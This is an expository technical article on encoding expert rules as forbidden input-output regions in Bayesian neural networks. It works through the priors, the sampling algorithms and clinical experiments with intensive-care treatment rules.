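# Encoding domain knowledge as forbidden input-output regions in learned models

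## What does it mean to forbid a region of inputs and outputs?

An output constraint is a rule about which outputs a predictive model may produce for certain inputs. People who know a field are often more confident in such rules than in any particular prediction. For example, a doctor may be unsure what will help a patient but sure that doing nothing is wrong. A model that learns only from examples picks up that knowledge only if the examples contain it. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) surveys ways to combine data with knowledge that exists independently of the data, and gives two reasons for doing so. There may be too little data, and a model fitted to data alone may break natural laws or safety guidelines.

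One such rule, from intensive care, requires a model to recommend treatment if a patient has high lactate and low bicarbonate. *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yang, Lorch and colleagues, 2020) imposed it on a neural network. Cells that run short of oxygen produce extra lactate, and bicarbonate, which buffers acid in the blood, falls as acid builds up. The combination often means shock. *Type B Lactic Acidosis* (Cardenas Fimbres, Cardenas Fimbres and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 126 intensive-care patients in which mortality reached 80% among those with acidic blood and lactate of at least 5 mmol/L (the normal range is 0.5 to 1.8). "Treatment" here means intravenous fluid or a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. For patients with low blood pressure, current sepsis guidelines recommend fluid first, then an early vasopressor if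 the pressure stays low, as summarised in *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice* (Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond, 2026).

The rule is a simplification, because lactate also rises in some patients whose tissues have plenty of oxygen, for instance after asthma drugs such as albuterol or in some cancers. Cardenas Fimbres and colleagues stress that the remedy in these cases is to treat the underlying cause.

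### Why a network fitted to data can break the rule

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs match recorded examples well on average, so errors on rare kinds of patients have little effect. Yang and colleagues worked with about 405,000 hourly patient records. If only 100 of them had fallen under the rule, they would have made up 0.025% of the total, and a network could have gotten every one wrong with almost no change in its score. Where there are no records, training doesn't directly constrain the output, which depends instead on what the network learned from other patients.

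Yang and colleagues created that last situation on purpose by deleting from the training data every record that fell under the lactate rule or a second rule about failing kidneys. They then trained an ordinary network of the Bayesian kind described below, and it broke the rules at 78% of 5,000 points sampled from the two regions. This result shows what can happen when the training data has no examples from a region, but it can't be used to estimate what happens with a few.

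Evidence from data without an artificial hole supports the same conclusion. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict death in hospital, some of them trained on MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database that Yang and colleagues also used. They took records of survivors with healthy readings and moved one vital sign at a time into a dangerous range. Three models detected between 22% and 38% of these cases on average, and one of them did not respond to abnormally slow breathing. The measurements in the training data are mostly middling values, with few at either extreme. Generating extra examples of deaths, or giving deaths more weight in training, did not fix the problem.

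I would not lean hard on the exact percentages.

The cases are synthetic, and real patients with one terrible reading and otherwise perfect ones may be very rare. The labels for nearly all the cases came from published normal ranges rather than patient outcomes. The direction of the result is still easy to believe, given how the data are distributed.

### The rule as a triple

To build a rule into a model, someone has to write it in a form that a computer can check. Yang and colleagues define a constraint as a triple:

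$$\mathcal{C} = (C_x,\; C_y,\; \circ)$$

A constraint has three parts. The first, $C_x$, is the set of inputs the constraint applies to. The second, $C_y$, assigns a set of outputs $C_y(x)$ to each input $x$ in $C_x$. The third is a symbol, either $\in$ or $\notin$. A model satisfies the constraint if, for every $x$ in $C_x$, its output is in $C_y(x)$ when the symbol is $\in$, or not in $C_y(x)$ when the symbol is $\notin$.

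In the clinical case, an input is a list of eight numbers: mean arterial pressure, age, weight, urine output, and the blood levels of lactate, bicarbonate, creatinine and urea nitrogen. The constrained inputs are the lists with lactate above one cut-off and bicarbonate below another. The output set is {treat} and the symbol is "in". The forbidden region is therefore every pair of a constrained input and the output "no treatment", and the permitted set at each constrained input is {treat}.

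Written this way, the rule fixes two of the eight numbers and leaves the other six free, so it also applies to patients with high blood pressure and to combinations of readings that no living person would have. A doctor who states the rule at the bedside may not intend it to cover all these cases.

### Positive and negative constraints

A positive constraint uses "in" to specify where the output should be, while a negative constraint uses "not in" to specify where it cannot be. When the output is one of a finite list of classes, either form can replace the other. If the only classes are "treat" and "no treatment", requiring the first is the same as forbidding the second. With three classes, forbidding one is the same as requiring one of the other two.

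For numerical outputs the swap still works as logic, but the two forms usually carry different amounts of information. Take a model with one input $x$ and one output $y$, and the rule that for $x$ from −1 to 1, outputs from 1 to 2.5 are forbidden:

$$C_x = [-1, 1], \qquad C_y = [1, 2.5], \qquad \circ = \notin$$

On a graph, the forbidden region is a box. A curve that obeys the rule may pass above or below the box, at any distance. Yang and colleagues use this box in one of their simulations, with training data that allow both kinds of curve. A positive constraint, such as "at $x = 0$ the output is 3", would instead fix the curve's value at that point.

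*Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks*, an earlier workshop paper by the same group (Yang, Lorch and colleagues, 2019), describes negative constraints on numerical outputs as weakly informative and positive ones as tending to be strongly informative. The group's own examples include exceptions. One negative constraint in the 2020 paper forbids everything except the values between 2.5 and 3, which confines the output to a narrow range. One positive constraint requires only that $x$ and $y$ never have opposite signs, which leaves half the number line open at every input except zero. How informative a constraint is depends on the size and shape of the permitted set. The choice between the two forms depends more on what the expert knows, and Yang and colleagues observe that a user typically has only one of the two.

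### Networks that predict a distribution

An ordinary network has one setting of its weights and returns one answer per input. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) assigns a probability to each of many possible settings. Four distributions describe how it works.

The prior is the probability of each weight setting $w$ before any data arrive. The usual choice gives every weight an independent bell curve centred on zero, all with the same spread $\sigma$:

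$$p(w) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}(w_i;\, 0,\, \sigma^2)$$

The likelihood measures how well a setting explains the data $D$, which consist of $N$ inputs with their recorded outputs:

$$p(D \mid w) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid x_n, w)$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, the probability of each setting after the data:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(w)\, p(D \mid w)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. A user sees none of this directly. What a user sees is the posterior predictive, the distribution of the output $y'$ at a new input $x'$, averaged over all settings in proportion to their posterior probability:

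$$p(y' \mid x', D) = \int p(y' \mid x', w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

No one can compute this integral exactly for a real network, so software samples weight settings from an approximate posterior and averages their predictions.

These formulas show why the prior matters for rare patients. If the training data contain no patients with high lactate and low bicarbonate, two weight settings that differ only in their predictions for such patients have the same likelihood, so only the prior can make one more probable than the other.

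### Hard, soft, and satisfied up to epsilon

A hard constraint must hold at every input it covers, whereas a soft one is only encouraged. For a model that returns a distribution, "hold" also needs a definition, and checking the mean prediction is not enough. Suppose that at $x = 0$ the predicted output is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The mean lies below the box, yet about 29% of the probability falls inside it, between 1 and 2.5. Checking the mean can also flag a violation where there is none. If half of the plausible networks output 0 and half output 3, each of them obeys the constraint, but their mean of 1.5 lies inside the box. Bekele and D'Oria (2026), in *SLP-ProbHard*, therefore require every random draw from the model, not only the mean, to obey a hard constraint.

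Yang and colleagues use a graded version of this idea. A BNN satisfies a constraint up to epsilon if at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of its predicted probability lies in the permitted set at every constrained input:

$$\int \mathbb{1}[\,y \circ C_y(x)\,]\; p(y \mid x)\, dy \;\geq\; 1 - \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } x \in C_x$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 where the output obeys the rule and 0 where it does not, so the integral adds up the permitted probability. The constraint is hard exactly when $\varepsilon = 0$. The bell curve above puts 29% of its probability in the box, so it satisfies the constraint only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.29.

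The condition is strict because it must hold at every constrained input. A model that gives the forbidden region a probability of 0.01 at almost all of these inputs, but 0.4 in one small corner, satisfies the constraint only up to 0.4. Its average over test points would still be close to 0.01. Counting wrong answers can also miss a violation, because it checks only the top-ranked class. A network that gives "treat" a probability of 0.6 recommends treatment and is counted as correct, even though it gives the forbidden output a probability of 0.4.

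Yang and colleagues state the definition for the prior predictive, the network's predictions before it has seen data. A hospital would care about the posterior predictive, its predictions after seeing data, which is how the 2019 paper states the goal. The two coincide only when rule-breaking weight settings have a prior probability of exactly zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the likelihood, so their posterior probability is also zero. If the prior probability is positive, data can increase it. For example, if rule-breaking settings hold 1% of the prior probability and explain the data 100 times as well as the rest, they end up with about half of the posterior.

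An ordinary BNN cannot reach $\varepsilon = 0$ exactly. Its likelihood for numerical outputs adds Gaussian noise, which gives every range of values some positive probability, and its likelihood for classes does the same for every class. This probability can be tiny. With the noise level of 0.1 that Yang and colleagues set in their simulations, a curve running 0.5 below the box has about three chances in ten million of landing in it. In practice, a hard constraint on such a network therefore applies to its output before the noise is added, or to the class it ranks first.

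### Where a rule can act

Von Rueden and colleagues distinguish four points at which knowledge can enter machine learning: the training data, the family of functions that the model can represent, the learning algorithm, and the finished model. For an output constraint, the main options are the prior, the training loss, the output layer and a check after training. A prior can make functions that break the constraint less probable before any data are seen. A penalty can make violations increase the loss, the score that training tries to minimise. An output layer can make violations impossible; *ENFORCE* (2025) gives simple examples, such as the sigmoid function, which bounds an output, and the softmax, which makes class probabilities sum to one. After training, one can compare the model's outputs with what is known and correct them, which *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*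 (2021) lists as post-processing. One can also try to prove that the model never violates the constraint.

Expert knowledge is hard to express in a BNN's prior, even though priors are meant for stating beliefs in advance of the data, because the prior is a distribution over weights. The clinical network of Yang and colleagues has two layers of 150 units and about 24,000 weights. No single weight represents the belief that lactate is dangerous, because each affects the output only in combination with thousands of others. Alberts and Bilionis (2025), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, call the prior "rarely meaningful" for this reason, and say that people default to independent bell curves because nobody can tell how a given weight prior constrains the outputs. *laplax* (2025), a paper on software for approximating posteriors, calls formulating a good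 prior on weights virtually impossible.

The default prior implies beliefs about patients that nobody chose. In a network with one output unit for "treat" and one for "no treatment", the bell curves are the same for both units. Before any data arrive, the network therefore gives treatment a probability of exactly one half for every patient, including the one in shock.

A function-space prior avoids this problem by letting a user specify beliefs about the network's input-output behaviour directly. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) describes such priors as a more intuitive way to represent what one knows. Much of this work takes its priors from Gaussian processes, distributions over functions that let a user specify, for example, how smooth or periodic a curve should be. But a Gaussian process cannot express a forbidden box, because its prediction at any single input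 is a bell curve, which has one peak and no gaps. It cannot allow outputs below 1 and above 2.5 while excluding those in between. Yang and colleagues instead keep the prior on the weights and reshape it so that a weight setting is more probable the better the resulting network obeys the rule.

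## How does a prior keep a network out of a forbidden region?

Yang and colleagues reshape the prior by multiplying the ordinary prior $p(w)$ by a score for how well the network obeys the rule. The result is the conditional output-constrained prior. In the 2020 version of the method it has this form:

$$p_{\mathcal{C}}(w) \;\propto\; p(w)\, \prod_{t=1}^{T} g\big(x_t,\, f(x_t; w)\big)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are inputs sampled from the constrained inputs $C_x$, $f(x_t; w)$ is the network's output at $x_t$ before any noise is added, and $g$ is the score for that output. Evaluating the prior at one weight setting means running the network on each of the $T$ inputs, scoring each output and multiplying the scores. This requires no patient records or labels.

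If two weight settings have the same ordinary prior and fit the data equally well, but one scores a thousandth as much as the other, its posterior probability is also a thousandth of the other's. This holds even if the two networks' predictions differ only for patients with no records.

### Sampling the constrained inputs

The set $C_x$ is usually infinite, so no one can score every input in it. The user picks a sampling distribution, and the prior depends only on the network's outputs at the points drawn. Yang and colleagues used 50 points in an experiment on predicting arm movements. A network that breaks the rule at 1% of the constrained inputs has a 61% chance of showing no violation at 50 random points. With 500 points the chance falls to 0.7%, but each step of the computation requires ten times as many evaluations of the rule.

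The sampling distribution also matters. Sampling each reading uniformly between its limits produces many combinations that no living patient has, but sampling close to real patients leaves unusual cases almost unchecked, and the rule may have been written for those cases.

The number of samples, $T$, also affects how strict the prior is. For forbidden regions, the 2019 paper averages the violation over the samples, while the 2020 paper multiplies the scores. If a network breaks the rule at one of 50 points, averaging divides the penalty by 50, while multiplying keeps the full penalty. In the 2020 paper, doubling $T$ roughly doubles the total penalty for a network that violates the rule everywhere.

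### Scores for known values and allowed classes

When an expert knows what value the output should take, the score is a bell curve centred on that value. If several values are acceptable, it is a weighted sum of bell curves, known as a Gaussian mixture:

$$g = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k\, \mathcal{N}\big(f(x_t; w);\; y_k(x_t),\; \sigma_C^2\big)$$

The values $y_k(x_t)$ are the acceptable outputs at $x_t$, the weights $\omega_k$ represent how much the expert favours each, and $\sigma_C$ sets how far an output may be from them. In one simulation, Yang and colleagues used two acceptable curves with equal weight and a $\sigma_C$ of 0.5. At $x = 0$, the curves pass through −0.5 and 3.5. An output of 1.5, halfway between them, is four standard deviations from each, and its score is about 1,500 times lower than that of an output on either curve.

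The mixture applies separately at each input, so the formula doesn't require a network to follow the same curve throughout. In this example, the curves are so far apart that a smooth function would have to pass through very low scores to switch between them. If the curves were close together or crossed, a network could follow one and then the other, so an expert who meant that the same law holds at every input would need a different score.

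For classification, the output is a list of class probabilities, and the score is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such lists:

$$g \;\propto\; \prod_{k} f_k(x_t; w)^{\,\alpha_k - 1}$$

Each class $k$ has a parameter $\alpha_k$, set high for allowed classes and low for forbidden ones. Yang and colleagues used 10 and 0.01 in their first clinical experiment. If there are two classes and "treat" is the allowed one, a network that gives "treat" a probability of 0.9 at a sampled patient scores nearly 1,000 times as high as one that gives it 0.5, which in turn scores about 3.5 million times as high as one that gives it 0.1.

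When two of three classes are allowed, setting $\alpha_k$ to 10 for those two makes the score highest when they have equal probability, a preference the expert never stated. Setting $\alpha_k$ to exactly 1 for the allowed classes removes this preference, and the general formula in the 2019 paper does this.

### The score for a forbidden region

For a forbidden region with numerical outputs, such as the box from the previous section, the score is a negative exponential:

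$$g = \exp\big\{-\gamma\; c\big(x_t, f(x_t; w)\big)\big\}$$

The function $c(x, y)$ is close to 1 when the pair $(x, y)$ lies well inside the region and close to 0 when it lies well outside. The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

To compute $c$, the user describes the region with inequalities of the form $h(x, y) \le 0$ that all hold inside it. For outputs from 1 to 2.5 these are $1 - y \le 0$ and $y - 2.5 \le 0$. A soft indicator $\sigma$ turns each inequality into a number near 1 if it holds and near 0 if it fails. Multiplying the numbers gives a result near 1 only if every inequality holds. If the forbidden region has several pieces, their results are added:

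$$c(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \prod_{k=1}^{K_j} \sigma\big(h_{jk}(x, y)\big)$$

The inequalities may be nonlinear and involve inputs as well as outputs, so the method can handle almost any region that a formula can describe.

A strict indicator, equal to 1 inside and 0 outside, would describe the region exactly but would be useless for training. The algorithms that fit Bayesian networks change the weights by following the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. A strict indicator is flat on both sides of the edge, so it gives a network inside the region no direction in which to move. The soft indicator replaces the step with a slope, built from two copies of tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1:

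$$\sigma(z) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\big(1 + \tanh(-\tau_0 z)\big)\big(1 + \tanh(-\tau_1 z)\big)$$

The usual settings are $\tau_0 = 15$ and $\tau_1 = 2$. The 2019 paper omits the factor of ¼ from the formula, which makes the same $\gamma$ sixteen times as strong for a box with two edges. This difference matters when copying settings from one paper to the other.

### A worked example

For the box with $\gamma = 10{,}000$ and slopes of 15 and 2, each sampled input lowers the logarithm of the prior by the log-penalty $\gamma c$.

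| Network output $y$ | Position | Log-penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | centre of the box | about 9,070 |
| 2.5 | upper edge | about 2,490 |
| 2.6 | 0.1 above the box | about 190 |
| 2.7 | 0.2 above the box | about 8 |
| 2.8 | 0.3 above the box | about 0.3 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 above the box | below 0.001 |

The penalties are natural logarithms, so even small ones matter. A penalty of 190 makes a weight setting about $10^{82}$ times less probable, and a penalty of 8 makes it about 3,000 times less probable.

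The penalty combines two slopes so that it pushes outputs out of the forbidden region without heavily penalizing those already outside. At $y = 2$, inside the region, the penalty falls at a rate of about 3,500 per unit as the output moves up towards the edge, which is a strong push. With a single tanh of slope 15, the rate would be only 0.09, because that function is almost flat so far from the edge, and a network that started inside the region could get stuck there. With a single tanh of slope 2, the push would be strong enough, but the penalty would still be about 1,190 at $y = 3$, half a unit outside the region. Multiplying the two functions gives a penalty that falls gradually inside the region and steeply outside it.

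The penalty isn't steep enough to stop at the edge of the box, though. The prior almost rules out an output of 2.6, which is permitted. The penalty drops below 1 only about 0.26 above the box, so the prior effectively excludes a somewhat larger region than the one the expert specified.

Whether this matters depends on how much room the constraint leaves. The box leaves plenty above and below it, but the constraint that forbids everything except the values between 2.5 and 3 leaves little. With the same settings, the penalty is about 3 in the middle of that range, about 8 at 2.7 and about 190 at 2.6. The prior therefore strongly favours a narrow strip at the centre, although the expert permitted the whole range.

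Doubling the steeper slope to 30 would roughly halve the margin but make the edge more abrupt. The margin is measured in the output's units, so the same slopes give a different physical margin if someone rescales the output, for instance from litres to millilitres.

A penalty of 9,070 is very large compared with the penalty from a single data point. With the simulations' noise level of 0.1, one recorded value of 1.75 penalizes a curve passing through 3 by about 78. It would take about 116 such records to outweigh the rule at one sampled input.

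### Why the missing constant does no harm

When a probability distribution $p(w)$ over the weights is multiplied by a score, the result no longer adds up to one. Normalizing it requires dividing by a constant $Z$, the total of this product over all weight settings, but no one can compute $Z$ with tens of thousands of weights.

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints*, object that the constant is hard to calculate and in many cases not even well defined, and that this limits the constraints the method can handle. The difficulty of calculating it turns out not to matter for fitting a network. Taking logarithms separates the constant from everything else:

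$$\log p_{\mathcal{C}}(w) = \log p(w) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log g\big(x_t, f(x_t; w)\big) - \log Z$$

The last term is the same for every $w$, so its gradient is zero and it cancels whenever an algorithm compares two weight settings. The standard algorithms use the prior only for such comparisons.

The objection that $Z$ may not exist is more serious, but it applies only to the Dirichlet score with a parameter below 1. That score grows without limit as the forbidden class's probability approaches zero, and larger weights can keep lowering that probability. The negative exponential never exceeds 1 and the Gaussian mixture has a maximum, so multiplying by either leaves a finite total.

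Whether the total stays finite depends on the network's units. Yang and colleagues used units with a bell-shaped response that never exceeds 1, so the ordinary prior falls faster than the score can grow, and the total is finite. Many networks instead use ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by about eight. The logarithm of the score can then grow with the cube of the weights while the logarithm of the prior falls only with their square, so the total is infinite and no proper prior exists. Keeping the Dirichlet parameters at 1 or above would avoid the problem, but a forbidden class would then need a value of exactly 1 and the allowed classes a higher one.

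Huang and colleagues also complain that the method provides no way to determine the relative weights of several rules, and that it needs rejection sampling to enforce a hard rule. The first complaint is fair in practice because, although each rule can have its own $\gamma$, a person has to choose it.

If $\gamma$ is learned from data, the constant $Z$ can't be ignored, because it changes with $\gamma$. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona, 2026) avoids this problem for a different kind of rule, linear equations such as "total heat is the sum of these two terms", by adjusting the predicted distribution instead of the prior. When the prediction is a bell curve, the adjustment has an exact formula that includes the constant, so the model can learn from data how strictly each equation should hold.

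In Marsh and colleagues' battery example, the learning worked for one of the two equations. The tolerance for the voltage law shrank to a tiny value, but the estimate for the heat balance barely moved from its prior, with a mean of −1.99 against −2 on the logarithmic scale and the same spread. They attribute the looser tolerance to measurement noise, but I think a simpler explanation is that the data contained almost no information about it. They leave inequalities, which a forbidden box requires, to future work.

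### Putting the prior into a standard algorithm

Because the prior is only a formula for $\log p_{\mathcal{C}}(w)$, it can replace the ordinary prior in existing software. Where the formula goes depends on the algorithm.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior by simulating motion. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares it to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface of varying height. The puck's position is a weight setting, and low ground is where the posterior probability is high. The algorithm gives the puck a random push, follows its path for a while, and then accepts or rejects the place where it ends up. The height of the surface is

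$$U(w) = -\log p_{\mathcal{C}}(w) - \log p(D \mid w)$$

Neal defines this height only up to "any constant that is convenient", so $Z$ can be dropped.

A forbidden region adds steep slopes to the surface that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo explores. At the edge of the box, the penalty changes at a rate of about 42,000 per unit of output, whereas one data point that the curve misses by 0.1 contributes a slope of 10. The sampler simulates a path across the surface in small steps. If a step is too long for such a steep slope, the simulation strays far from the true path, and the sampler usually rejects the result. Yang and colleagues therefore advise a smaller step size than the ordinary prior needs. They regard the method as the gold standard for accuracy but too slow for large problems. Even for a network with only ten hidden units, they discarded the first 10,000 samples and then kept every tenth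 one until they had 1,000.

Stein variational gradient descent, introduced by Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, moves a fixed group of weight settings, called particles, towards the posterior together. With $S$ particles $w_1, \dots, w_S$, each particle $w$ moves in this direction:

$$\frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \Big[\, k(w_s, w)\, \nabla_{w_s} \big(\log p_{\mathcal{C}}(w_s) + \log p(D \mid w_s)\big) + \nabla_{w_s} k(w_s, w) \Big]$$

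The function $k$ measures how close two particles are. The gradient of the log-probabilities pulls particles towards probable weights, and the final term pushes neighbours apart so that they do not all converge on the same point. A single particle has no neighbours, so the algorithm reduces to gradient ascent towards one best network. The formula uses only gradients, so $Z$ vanishes here too. Yang and colleagues chose this algorithm for their 2019 clinical data, with 50 particles and 1,500 iterations.

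Bayes by Backprop approximates the posterior by a separate bell curve for each weight and learns the centre and spread of each one. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, do this by minimising a cost estimated from sampled weights $w^{(i)}$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \log q(w^{(i)} \mid \theta) - \log p_{\mathcal{C}}(w^{(i)}) - \log p(D \mid w^{(i)}) \Big]$$

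The distribution $q$ is the set of bell curves, and $\theta$ holds their centres and spreads. Earlier methods often needed an exact formula for the distance between $q$ and the prior, which would have ruled out a prior that contains a neural network. The method of Blundell and colleagues needs only the value of the log-prior at each sample. Leaving out $Z$ shifts the loss by a constant and does not move its minimum. The method only doubles the number of quantities to learn, so it suits larger networks than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does.

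All three algorithms must run the network on the $T$ sampled inputs, as well as on the data, each time they evaluate the prior. In the training loop, the log-score looks much like a penalty added to the loss, and a later section discusses this similarity.

### What the sampled functions look like

Where an ordinary BNN has no data, its predictions are uncertain and its sampled curves spread out. An output-constrained prior changes this spread according to the shape of the permitted set.

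When the permitted set is a narrow gap, the curves have to pass through it, so the uncertainty shrinks. Yang and colleagues show this by requiring outputs between 2.5 and 3 for inputs from −0.3 to 0.3. The spread of the predictions drops sharply there compared with the ordinary network. It should also narrow somewhat just outside that range, because a smooth curve that passes through the gap must be close to it at nearby inputs. The smaller spread comes from the rule, not from any observation, so it is only as trustworthy as the rule. In this simulation, the curve that generated the data passes through 1 at $x = 0$, well below the gap, so the rule concentrated the predictions around a value that the true function does not take there.

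A bounded box, by contrast, leaves room on both sides, so the sampled curves can split into a group above it and a group below. The 2019 paper demonstrates this split with a taller box, covering outputs from −5 to 3, and 75 particles moved by Stein variational gradient descent. The usual plot of a BNN, a mean with a shaded band, would hide the split, so plotting individual curves is safer.

The share of curves on each side of the box is harder to interpret, because the sampler will practically never cross from one side to the other. The output at any given input changes gradually as the weights do, so to get from a curve above the box to one below it, the sampler has to take the output through the box at every sampled input. With the settings of the worked example, that means crossing an energy hill of about 9,000. The puck in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has an average kinetic energy of one half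 per weight, or about 15 for a network with ten hidden units, one input and one output.

A single run therefore stays on the side where it first settled. The same hill blocks particles, but they start in different places and can end up on both sides. If 50 of 75 curves run above the box, that fraction may depend as much on where the particles started as on the posterior probability of being above. A user who needs that probability would have to estimate it another way.

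### Fitting the rule once and reusing it

The conditional prior requires recomputing the scores at every step for every new dataset. A hospital group that applies one set of clinical rules at twenty hospitals would repeat the same work twenty times.

The 2020 version of the method offers an amortised output-constrained prior for this situation, which spreads the computation over many uses. Before any labelled data is used, software adjusts a distribution over weights until networks drawn from it tend to obey the rule at sampled constrained inputs. The fitted distribution then serves as the prior for each dataset, with no further scoring. Yang and colleagues restrict it to a Gaussian, which is easy to store, sample from and use in any of the algorithms above. They also restrict this variant to regression and two-class problems, whereas the conditional prior can handle any number of classes.

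A Gaussian prior is limited when the permitted networks can pass either above or below the forbidden box. On the straight line between any two weight settings, a Gaussian's density never falls below the lower of its values at the two ends. If one end is a network that passes above the box and the other is a network that passes below it, some network on the line goes through the box. A Gaussian that gives reasonable density to both ends must also give reasonable density to that forbidden network, so a Gaussian that fits the rule well will tend to settle on one side. The Gaussians that Bayes by Backprop fits to the posterior have the same limitation.

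Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, developed the two-stage idea further. They express a rule as a loss $\phi(w, x) \ge 0$, which is zero when the network obeys the rule at $x$, and fit a Gaussian $q(w)$ by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\Big[ -\sum_{i} \frac{\phi(w, x_i)^2}{2\tau^2} \Big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The expectation favours weights that obey the rule on unlabelled inputs $x_i$. The KL term measures how far $q$ is from the ordinary prior and pulls $q$ back towards it. $\tau$ balances the two terms, and as it grows the result returns to the ordinary prior. Before the Gaussian approximation, the result is again the ordinary prior multiplied by a score, and Sam and colleagues describe the method of Yang's group as a special case of theirs. Their method works with any rule that has a suitable loss,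 so it is no longer restricted to two classes. One of their examples has ten classes of handwritten digits and a rule that the image background should not matter.

They also tested whether one Gaussian is enough. On the digits, accuracy rose step by step as they replaced it with mixtures of up to five Gaussians. This fits the worry about single peaks, though the rule for the digits has no forbidden box to go around.

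A prior fitted to one network design can't be used directly in another, because it is a distribution over the first network's weights. Sam and colleagues transfer it by adjusting a prior for the new network until the functions drawn from it resemble those drawn from the fitted prior. This doesn't require the rule, which helps if a hospital cannot share the patient data behind its thresholds. They reproduced the two clinical rules of Yang's group on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive-care database. Networks drawn from the ordinary prior had an average rule loss of 0.287, compared with 0.0006 for the fitted prior. After transfer to a wider network, the loss was 0.004 or less, compared with 0.293 for that network's ordinary prior.

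Those figures describe networks that have seen no labelled data. After Sam and colleagues trained on the patient records, the rule loss was 0.1619 with the fitted prior and 0.1624 with the ordinary one, a difference within the statistical error. They explain that the clinical rule overlaps with what the labels already teach, so the prior has less to add. That accounts for the small gap between the two models, but the loss also rose from almost nothing to 0.16 during training. The loss counts a correct but hesitant "treat" as partly wrong, so it is not a violation rate. Even so, training on the records moved the network far from a prior that obeyed the rule almost perfectly.

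## What did the experiments with output-constrained priors show?

A network that obeys a rule before training may still break it afterwards, so the useful test of an output-constrained prior is how the trained network behaves. Yang and colleagues ran five such tests on real data. The 2019 workshop paper reports two, on intensive care and arm movement, and the 2020 paper reports three, on intensive care again, criminal risk scores and credit. Each test compares a network trained with the output-constrained prior (the constrained network) with an ordinary BNN trained without the rule.

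### Two laboratory rules in intensive care

In the 2020 clinical study, Yang and colleagues imposed the lactate rule and the kidney rule after deleting every training record that either rule covered. The kidney rule requires treatment if creatinine and urea nitrogen are high and urine output is low.

Of the 5,000 points sampled from the two regions, the ordinary network broke a rule at 78.3% (about 3,900) and the constrained network at 13.6% (680). That is a large reduction, but it is not enough if the rules must never be broken. At each of these 680 points, the constrained network ranks "no treatment" first, so it gives the forbidden answer a probability of at least one half. It therefore satisfies the rules only up to an epsilon of 0.5 or more.

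The 5,000 test points were sampled from these regions, not drawn from patients. The prior also uses points sampled from these regions, so the test measures how well the network learned the rule as written and provides little information about the ward patients the rule would apply to.

On held-out patient records, accuracy fell from 0.738 to 0.706 while the F1 score rose from 0.222 to 0.290. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of treated cases that the network catches, and the share of its treatment recommendations that match what staff did. The two scores seem to disagree, but together they determine how many recommendations were right. If $A$ is the accuracy and $F$ the F1 score for the "treat" class, correct treatment recommendations make up this share of all records:

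$$TP = \frac{F\,(1 - A)}{2\,(1 - F)}$$

The ordinary network correctly recommended treatment in 3.7% of the records, and the constrained one did so in 6.0%. Subtracting these figures from each network's accuracy gives the share of correct "no treatment" answers, which fell from 70.1% to 64.6%. On balance, the constrained network recommended treatment in about 7.7 percentage points more of the records, and staff had given treatment in only 29% of those.

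This doesn't necessarily count against the rule, because the records show what staff did, which may differ from what the patient needed. The accuracy figures are weak evidence in any case, because at least 70.1% of the test records must be untreated cases. A program that always answered "no treatment" would score at least 0.701, and the constrained network scored 0.706.

### A blood-pressure rule, with and without data

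The 2019 version of the clinical task used about 298,000 records, each with nine measurements, and a network with two layers of 200 units. Its one rule required action whenever mean blood pressure was below 65. This constrained region contained 58% of the data, and deleting those records left about 125,000.

Yang and colleagues trained both networks twice, once on all the records and once without the records the rule applies to. The violation rate here is the share of predictions on held-out points that broke the rule.

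| Training data | Column label in the 2019 paper | Violation rate, ordinary | Violation rate, constrained | Test accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pressure records kept | "filtered" | 0.132 | 0.126 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| Low-pressure records deleted | "unfiltered" | 0.117 | 0.039 | 0.647 | 0.649 |

The column labels in the paper are almost certainly swapped. The drop from 0.117 to 0.039 appears under "unfiltered", but the caption describes a threefold drop in the experiment with filtering, and no other pair of numbers in the table fits. The "unfiltered" columns also list violations during training as "N/A", which makes sense only if the training data had no records covered by the rule. The first column above follows the caption.

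On that reading, the prior cut violations by two thirds when the training data had no low-pressure patients, but hardly at all when the data included them. Yang and colleagues regard this as correct Bayesian behaviour, since enough data will outweigh a prior. The result is also consistent with the negligible effect that Sam and colleagues later found on MIMIC-IV with a different prior.

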